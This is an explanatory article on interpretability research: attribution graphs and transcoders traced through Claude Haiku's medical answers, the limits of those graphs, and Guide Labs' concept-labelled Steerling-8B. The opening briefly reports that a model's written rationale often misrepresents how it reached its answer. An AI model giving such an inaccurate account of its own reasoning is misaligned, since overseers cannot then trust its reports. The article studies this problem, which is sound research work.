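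After answering, Haiku wrote a rationale that named preeclampsia. Because a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it computed its answer, Lindsey and colleagues studied the features that led to the answer instead of relying on the rationale.

### A readable stand-in for part of the network

Models like Haiku have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately. The units in MLP layers often seem to have several meanings, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced these units with features from a second trained model called a transcoder.

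A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder's features for the layer's original units and trace how one feature affects another.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Let xₗ be the activations that enter layer l and yₗ the real output of its MLP. The transcoder computes feature activations aₗ and a predicted output ŷₗ:

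aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. Training adjusts the numbers in E and D to reduce the squared difference between yₗ and ŷₗ across all layers, with a penalty for each active feature. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

### From active features to a graph

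The transcoder's errors build up over many layers, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze attention by recording how much each token drew on every other token in the real run and treating those amounts as fixed. With both adjustments, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the stand-in works in the same way as Haiku.

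Freezing attention also makes the direct effects between features simple to calculate. If feature s has activation aₛ and a weight wₛₜ to a later feature t, then

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The total input to t is the sum of these contributions, including those from the prompt's tokens and from error terms. An attribution graph shows tokens, active features, error terms and likely answers as nodes, and the contributions as arrows between them.

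Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important nodes, the researchers ignore whether each contribution is positive or negative, and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If pregnancy supplied half of the input to preeclampsia, and preeclampsia supplied 60% of the input to "visual symptoms", that path would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If A is the table of all the shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

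B = A + A² + A³ + …

The researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining ones account for about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set.

In the last step, people read passages that activate each remaining feature, write a label for it, and group features with similar roles into what Anthropic calls a supernode. In the pregnancy case, some features responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to symptoms of the condition, and others to any discussion of it, and the researchers grouped them all as "preeclampsia". Without grouping, the graphs would be hard to read because the features are so specific. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.

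### What the graph showed

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but Haiku's preeclampsia features were active. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for high blood pressure. Features for abdominal pain, headache and liver abnormalities contributed much less. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder inflammation and blocked bile flow were also active.

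Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before running the test, so they could not adjust them to fit the result.

The content of the new answer is better evidence than the change itself, since interfering with a network often changes its answer whatever the features mean. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared interventions on labelled features with interventions on random ones in four factual tasks. In three of the four, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Haiku switched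 to a question that suits the rival diagnosis, which random interference would be much less likely to produce.

### Why the gallbladder lost

The experiment partly answers the contrastive question "Why ask about her vision rather than her appetite?" The question about appetite ranked second, and the preeclampsia features kept it from ranking first.

A doctor would also want to know which facts about the patient put preeclampsia ahead. Pregnancy was the strongest input to preeclampsia, but it may have supported the rival too, since gallstones and blocked bile flow are also more common in pregnancy. Suppose that the diagnosis with the larger total input determines Haiku's question, and that the contributions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

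| Fact | Preeclampsia | Gallbladder disorder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| High blood pressure | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Abdominal pain | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Liver enzymes | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Pregnancy contributes most to preeclampsia, but it is not the main reason preeclampsia led the gallbladder disorder. Without pregnancy, preeclampsia would still lead by 4.0 to 3.5, but without the high blood pressure, the gallbladder disorder would lead by 6.5 to 5.5. Fever in the flu example was also the strongest input without being the main reason for the diagnosis.

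Haiku's real numbers may be quite different. The reported experiment suppressed the diagnosis, not the facts that led to it. A simple check would be to edit those facts in the prompt, giving the patient normal blood pressure in one version and removing the pregnancy in another, and see which edit changes the question.

It is also unclear whether preeclampsia suppressed the rival diagnosis or only scored higher. Features for asking about appetite could have been inactive because preeclampsia suppressed them or because they received too little input. By default the graph includes only active features, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

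Anthropic's researchers had the same problem with a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Haiku answered "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it said it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar people suppress it. A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would leave out these features because they are inactive, so the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. Comparing prompts about a pregnant patient and one who isn't pregnant might similarly show what held back the gallbladder diagnosis.

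### A chest-pain question without a clear source

Lindsey and colleagues chose textbook symptoms for the pregnancy case and call it a proof of concept. They were less successful with the case of a 45-year-old man who had a month of fatigue, worsening breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening. Haiku suggested asking him about chest pain.

Heart-failure features were active and received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active and made the output "chest" more likely. But those features received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not say what had activated them.

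Asking about chest pain is sensible because it helps distinguish acute coronary syndrome, where it is more typical, from heart failure. The graph doesn't show whether Haiku chose the question for that reason. The researchers also couldn't tell whether it mattered that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. Haiku may have asked simply because texts about heart trouble often mention chest pain. A doctor who saw only a path from "acute coronary syndrome" to "chest pain" would probably find it as convincing as the path from "preeclampsia" to "visual disturbances".

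In the case of a woman with a sudden, severe headache, Haiku asked about neck stiffness. The graph shows that it did so largely because of features for bleeding around the brain, a reasonable suspicion. Features for meningitis symptoms were also active, although meningitis was unlikely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Haiku applies many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

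### How much the graphs leave out

Anthropic's team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. They say even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder by removing the error terms and letting it replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model entirely. The resulting model gave the same top answer as the original 50% of the time. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, since very easy tokens would have inflated the result. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, but there is little reason to expect a better match there, because the Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

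Error terms make the arithmetic correct and contribute to other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled letters and odd capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

The interventions also had to be surprisingly strong. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero was not enough. When they added a feature that had been inactive, they often used an activation well above its normal range. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism, so an intervention must overcompensate for the rest. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

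A transcoder feature is never negative in normal use, so no patient's record could give it a negative value. Changing the answer by making features negative shows that they can control it, but the answer might have stayed the same if the features had just been inactive.

The arrows have some predictive value. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse further on. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the method's arithmetic. The most informative tests are therefore those that measure effects on Haiku's final answers.

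### Adding the missing attention

Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model drew on one token rather than another, and for some prompts that choice is all that needs explaining. Haiku, for example, correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer to the "B" in the question but didn't show how Haiku picked B over A and C.

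In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied part of the missing explanation. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each of which scores how relevant one token is to another. If q is the list of activations at the token doing the looking, and k is the list at the token it might draw on, the head's score is

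score = qᵀWk

where W is a table of numbers specific to that head. The researchers write q as a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and k as a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for errors and constants:

score = Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + remaining terms

A large term identifies two features that together directed the head's attention. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the results supported their account. They could not explain in any detail how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

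When a user asks Haiku whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads responds if the fruit and the colour match, and another responds if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that feed these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

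To make these calculations manageable, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in place of the transcoder. As a result, effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums, and an explanation may hold only for prompts very close to the original. The method also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to one token over another. A token may get the most attention because the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for the important alternatives by hand.

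### A transcoder that skips a step

A stand-in can produce the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a tiny network that the researchers built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It answers "yes" if a ≠ b and c ≠ d.

The first layer has four units:

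ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, exactly one of the first two units is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two units do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single unit, which adds the four activations, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is 1 only if both pairs differ, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that should give "yes". A graph based on these features would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, but removing the second-layer unit from the real network destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to their own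 layer, recovered both steps.

Training favours the shortcut because the penalty for an active feature depends on the combined length of what it writes to all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, whereas two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total of 2. With nine layers, the figures are 3 and 9. (The actual formula also flattens out for large values.) The transcoder therefore reduces the penalty by doing as much as possible in early features, whether or not the network works that way.

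The same researchers found signs of this in real language models. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Google's Gemma 2, the two kinds of transcoder led to conflicting explanations of how the model produces the word "sell" to complete a phrase from a widely used software licence.

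The per-layer version found features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked alongside features specific to the licence. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer version had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so this is weaker evidence than the toy network provides, but memorisation alone would not explain why the verb features also matter for an invented licence.

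Anthropic's researchers had seen something similar with the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

The transcoder's bias toward shortcuts removes intermediate steps but doesn't add any, so it gives little reason to doubt the preeclampsia step that the graph found. Suppressing preeclampsia in Haiku itself also had the expected effect. The arrow from pregnancy to preeclampsia is less certain, because it could stand for several steps that the transcoder merged.

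### More than one explanation can fit

Even a transcoder without this bias might not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied small networks that compute logical functions and found that several incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same network's behaviour could pass the usual tests.

Suppose, for example, that a network must determine whether exactly one of two statements is true. One half of the network checks that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. The other half checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network outputs "yes" if either check succeeds.

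Each half gives the right answer for every input, so deleting either one doesn't change the network's output. Two researchers who isolate different halves will report different algorithms, and each can show that their half reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

Redundancy was already a problem when explaining GPT-2's answers by single units, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. A graph that passes its tests may therefore be one of several that would have passed. A doctor can most safely rely on claims that hold under every correct explanation, such as which question Haiku outputs when the blood pressure in the prompt is normal.

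### Grouping features automatically

Reading a graph usually takes a trained researcher one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Hospitals could not spend that long on every diagnosis, so several groups have tried to automate the grouping and labelling. They mostly test their methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had shown that Haiku answers this partly by activating features for Texas, and that replacing them with features for California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A good automatic method should identify Texas as the intermediate step without a researcher's help.

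Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took the simplest approach. They gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature in a graph and asked it to sort the features into groups. They then used two tests to compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In both tests, another model was given a description of a group. It had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group in the first test, and the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features in the second.

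| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Random groups | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it sorted the features using the same kind of description that the test relies on. People also consider how features connect to each other in the graph, which the automatic method doesn't take into account. The comparison on passages, which ended in a tie, is probably fairer.

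The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it did the opposite. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show how the model reached its answer. Each graph cost between a few cents and about 60 cents.

Birardi and Paulo judged groups by whether they could control the answer. Their method runs each feature on a few related prompts and uses fixed rules to classify it by the words it responds to. For a question whose answer is Indianapolis, they might suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital, amplify those for Minnesota, and check whether the model now names Saint Paul. They compared this with random features, matched in number and layer:

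| Question | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Only 4.2% of the swaps between states succeeded when the most influential features were chosen regardless of their labels. The labels therefore contain useful information beyond the features' influence. In 49 swaps meant to produce the answer "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups made by people 38 times, although the groups for the state being replaced were automatic in both cases.

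These success rates are higher than a user would get by trying one combination of groups at one strength. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. The random features had a similar advantage, so the comparison with them is fair.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, who had found ordinary units to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, also built a system that needs no transcoder. The system, presented in *ADAG* (2026), describes each unit in Llama 3.1 8B by the words in the prompt that contributed to its activation and the answers it made more or less likely. It groups units with similar profiles, and language models then write labels and score them by simulation, much as OpenAI did for GPT-2.

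The researchers compared machine-written labels with one human expert's labels for eight groups that people had already made. Both sets of labels predicted which words mattered about equally well, with correlations of 0.77 for the machine's and 0.78 for the expert's. The machine's labels predicted the effect on the answer better, scoring 0.81 against the expert's 0.65. But the machine's score is for the best of 20 attempts at each label, chosen by the same measure, which would raise it even if the typical attempt were no better than the expert's.

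Arora and colleagues also ran the whole process automatically on the Dallas question. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This intervention is gentler than multiplying activations by negative numbers, as Anthropic did, so its effect is easier to interpret. Setting most of the other groups to zero had little effect.

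Automatic labels are harder to check when nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a model shortlist ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma 2 went on to write "of the Flathead River". The researchers think this suggests that Gemma 2 was planning ahead, but they did not report an intervention to test it. A graph for the chest-pain prompt would also need to be tested with an intervention, even if its labels looked sensible.

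## Steerling-8B, a language model with labelled concepts built in

Attribution graphs depend on a second model that never fully matches the one being explained. Guide Labs, an interpretable-AI company, avoids this problem by building labelled concepts into its language model, Steerling-8B, from the start of training. The company released the model in February 2026 and described it in detail that June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). For each passage Steerling writes, the company's software can list the parts of the prompt that mattered, the concepts that contributed and the training passages that resemble the output.

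Steerling-8B extends the concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues applied to knee X-rays. Their network used ten findings, all scored by radiologists. Steerling has 33,732 labelled concepts and was trained on more than a trillion tokens of text, far too much for people to annotate.

### Building the concept library

Guide Labs automated the annotation with a system called Atlas. Atlas split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model from the company Mistral write 10 to 15 tags for each. A passage on finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, for example, got tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "streaks". This produced about 14 million distinct tags.

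Atlas then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. The Mistral model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 clusters that scored badly. Mistral then wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates cut the number of clusters by almost half. Most of the final concepts are topics, such as "Fire behavior and resistance", but the list also includes about 80 tones of writing.

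Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the training text. These annotations fit the text fairly loosely. On a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text, Mistral's ratings averaged 2.94 for the concepts assigned by the smaller model, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the tags. People who rated a small sample of the earlier annotations gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

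The annotations also don't show which words in a chunk express a concept. If k₁, k₂, … are a concept's activations on the tokens of a chunk, Steerling's estimate that the concept appears somewhere in it is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give an estimate of 0.86. Training pushes this estimate towards 1 if the chunk has the annotation and towards 0 if it doesn't. One strongly activated token is enough for a high estimate, and the model has to learn which token that should be.

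### A sum that is always exact

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. For each token, 32 ordinary layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would multiply h by a set of weights, W, to get the score for each possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

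h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each labelled concept has a direction Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, and at most 32 of them are active on a token. The directions U belong to 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model developed during training, of which at most 128 are active. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Multiplying each part by W gives

score = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

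Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the weights for the word "diversify" are (2, 1), so that its score is 8. A concept labelled "investing" has the direction (2, 1) and an activation of 0.8, and an unlabelled concept has the direction (1, 2) and an activation of 0.5. The first row of the table shows how the score divides. In the second row, a meaningless direction, (0, 1), has replaced the one for "investing":

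| Direction for "investing" | "Investing" | Unlabelled concept | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.0 |

The sum is exact in both rows because the residual makes up any difference, so exactness is not evidence that a label is right or that the concept matters. For the same reason, in normal use the output layer receives the same h as it would without a concept layer.

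*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original, stricter design, which had no residual, so the output layer received only the concepts. Guide Labs later kept the residual because a smaller model trained without it scored about 31% instead of 36% on a test of common sense.

An exact sum is useful for answering contrastive questions directly, as in the flu and meningitis example, and for predicting the effect of an edit. For instance, setting "investing" to zero, with the other parts unchanged, lowers the score for "diversify" by exactly 4.0. But this prediction holds only for one score at one step. If the edit changes a word, everything Steerling writes afterwards may change too, in ways that can't be predicted from the sum.

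### An answer about savings

One of Guide Labs' examples comes from a version of Steerling trained for conversation. A user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warned of the risk and recommended diversifying. These concepts contributed most to one chunk of the answer:

| Concept | Contribution, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 17 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 11 |
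| Retail Speculative Trading | 9.4 |
| Small Number Representations | 8.5 |
| Second-Person Address | 6.4 |

The concepts are sensible. Three concern the subject, "Second-Person Address" fits advice addressed to "you", and "Small Number Representations" may reflect the word "one" or the numbered list. The figures are harder to interpret. The display gives no total for the chunk, so a reader can't tell whether these five concepts account for most of it or very little. It also shows no alternative answer, and "Risk and Danger" might have supported several pieces of advice equally.

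The answer also wrongly describes the risk of holding one stock as "systemic risk", which means a threat to the whole financial system. The actual risk is that the particular company may do badly, which is why diversifying helps. The explanation doesn't help a reader find this mistake, because the label "Risk and Danger" would fit the correct term equally well.

The software shades each word of the prompt according to its effect on the output. To measure that effect, it starts with a blank in place of the word, moves in small steps towards the real word, and adds up the resulting changes in the score. Steerling is better suited to this than most language models because its training constantly replaced words with the same blank. However, training included only blanks and real words, not the mixtures between them, so Guide Labs overstates the match when it describes the whole path as states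 the model was trained on.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Guide Labs sets five conditions that a model must meet to count as "inherently interpretable":

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the score | By design |
| Agreement | The contributions predict how an edit will change the score | By design, for edits within the concept layer |
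| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edited state | By suitable training |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the concept encodes | Only measurement can show this |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Only measurement can show this |

The unit labelled "stiff neck" that really tracked emergency admissions would meet the first two conditions, because it was part of the calculation and its weight correctly predicted the effect of changing it. It would fail on interpretation because its label was wrong. Guide Labs gives a similar example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so the label would be incomplete even though the number beside it was right.

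### Are the labels accurate?

The same Mistral model wrote the tags and labels and judged most of the results, so a test with people is especially valuable. Guide Labs showed nine people the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept, but not the concept's label. Across 100 concepts, they rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, as borderline in 27% and as incoherent in 17%. Each person also wrote a name for the concept.

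Eight people then rated how well several names for each of 34 concepts fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Labels borrowed from two kinds of similar concept averaged 2.72 and 2.08. Machine-written labels can therefore be at least as good as human ones, although Mistral had more to work from: it saw 50 to 100 tags, while the people writing names saw only the words.

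This study tested whether a label fits a group of passages, not whether Steerling's concept responds to the right thing in them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, provides some evidence on the second question. It reports a detection score of 96.2%, the chance that a passage with a concept ranks above one without it. If that score held for a concept found in only one passage in 1,000, about 38 unrelated passages in every 1,000 would still rank above a typical correct one. The score also depends on a model's annotations of which passages have the concept.

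Another measure tests whether a concept's label fits its effect on the output, an effect that OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 did not cover. Mistral rated how well the words each concept promotes most matched its label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a good match with some noise.

The unlabelled concepts have none of this supervision. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names some of them based on the words they promote. One promotes British spellings, and another promotes words for "you" in six languages. These names are guesses made after training, much like the names given to units in an ordinary network. The unlabelled concepts also scored lower than the labelled ones on a measure of coherence.

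### How much of the prediction do they carry?

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding up the sizes of the three parts of a score, ignoring whether each is positive or negative, and working out the share that comes from concepts. The average for the finished model was 87.6%. However, this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction a user can read. Three very different invented cases give almost the same result:

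| Case | Labelled | Unlabelled | Residual | Score | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts dominate | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Unlabelled concepts dominate | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| The concepts nearly cancel | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 87.5% |

In the second case, the labelled concepts account for an eighth of the score. In the last case, the concepts together add only 1 to the score, the same as the residual. The second case is a real possibility because the unlabelled concepts were trained to reproduce whatever the labelled ones left out. A separate figure for the labelled concepts would be much more useful.

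The company's main claim is that interpretability improves with scale. In small models, coverage and the match between labels and promoted words both improved with more computing power. Steerling scored slightly below the forecasts based on those models, with coverage of 87.6% instead of 91.9% and a match score of 3.77 instead of 3.87.

### Steering by concept

If a concept does what its label suggests, strengthening it should make the model write about that topic. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783, but text quality fell by 16%. A language model did the scoring, and the only comparison was with text written without steering.

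The technical report adds a more demanding comparison, in which the prompt simply describes the concept. Mistral scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2, and Guide Labs combined the two average scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
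| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the output was clearly lower in quality. Even after further training, steering's combined score only matched the score Guide Labs had measured for prompting on the earlier model.

Steering adds a concept's direction to the network's activations before they reach the concept layer, so the exact sum cannot be used to predict the effect. Before the further training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond by adding a concept's direction and rewarding the model for activating the concept and favouring words typical of it. This made steering more useful but weaker as evidence of how the model normally uses a concept, because a model trained to write about investing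 when someone adds the "investing" direction may not use that concept in the same way without steering.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that editing concepts reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The method included copying the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into responses to harmful prompts. This may be a practical safeguard, but it is little evidence that the labels are accurate, because copying a refusal's activations could produce a refusal even if the labels were wrong.

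### The cost in performance

Guide Labs compared Steerling with other models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
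| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling scored higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but ten points lower than LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about the same compute as those two. Guide Labs' description of Steerling as ahead of models with comparable training budgets is therefore not true of LLaDA. The concept layer may not have caused the gap, because Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many words late in the main training run and had included too little mathematics and code.

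A fairer test compares models that differ only in the concept layer. Guide Labs trained such pairs at several sizes, using both the diffusion design and the usual next-token design. The models with concepts made slightly worse predictions, but the gap didn't grow as the models got larger. This is the strongest result in the report, and it suggests that a much larger model could have a concept layer without predicting much worse.

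### Three objections

Steerling's concept layer comes after 32 layers that nobody has explained. If Steerling were given the case of the pregnant patient from Anthropic's study, the concept layer might show that a concept for pregnancy complications had raised the score for "visual", but not how the model had combined the pregnancy with the high blood pressure. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to trace a concept's activation back to words in the prompt, but the method skips every step in between. Guide Labs accepts this limit and defines interpretability as a guarantee about specified questions, not a claim that people can understand the whole model.

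The second objection is leakage, in which a concept carries information beyond what its label describes. Guide Labs tried to prevent this during training by often giving the output layer the annotations instead of the model's own activations, which then had less chance to pick up other information. It phased this out by the end of training because a model in use has no annotations. The match between labels and promoted words did not get worse, but that measure would miss extra information carried by the exact value of an activation. None of the report's four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly, unlike the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues.

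In a product demonstration in *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) asked Steerling to describe a computer scientist, and it wrote a text that assumed the scientist was a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. The concept may carry hidden information about gender, or it may promote words such as "businessman". Either way, few users would guess from the label that it controlled gender, and they wouldn't know what else suppressing it might change. Plant and Guo suggest that the result should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring, but one edited description can't justify that confidence.

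The third objection, from a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to have readable concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design rules out the simplest version of this, because every active concept contributes to the score. But the earlier layers could still determine the answer by themselves, and the concept layer would then only label it.

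Guide Labs has some evidence against this. During training it randomly dropped some of the residual, which pushed the model to rely on its concepts, and removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. But the unlabelled concepts were still there, and removing them as well would show how much the model can do with labelled concepts alone. It would also be useful to train a small version on shuffled annotations, like the random baselines for sparse autoencoders, and see whether its interpretability scores fall. Outsiders can't easily do this because Guide Labs has not released the training code.

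### Where did the answer come from?

The explanation of the savings answer also included three training passages. One contained the warning "even here there is risk", and another was about someone with $500,000 tied up in stocks. All three had a similarity of 0.96 to the chunk. According to the report, the search only finds passages that resemble the output and does not estimate what would happen if a passage were removed from training, because that calculation is impractical for a model of this size.

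Guide Labs' definition of this kind of explanation requires the similarity to reflect how the model itself represents text. Steerling does not fully meet this requirement, because the stored representations of the 11 billion chunks come from the smaller model that annotated them. A further network converts Steerling's activations into the form that the smaller model would have produced for the same words. If the conversion were perfect, the same words would produce the same list whichever model had written them.

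Guide Labs made stronger claims in its announcements than in its report. In February, it said it could trace text to the training data that "drove the output". In March, it wrote of behaviour "traced to specific training influences", and its chief executive promised "full training data traceability" in an updated version of Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by MIT News, every token can be "traced back to its origins". By June, Plant and Guo were accurately describing the passages as the "most similar" ones.

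In one of the March examples, the search returned passages about Abraham Lincoln for the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president. The passages are similar to the statement in subject and style, but a model could not have learned about Obama from them.

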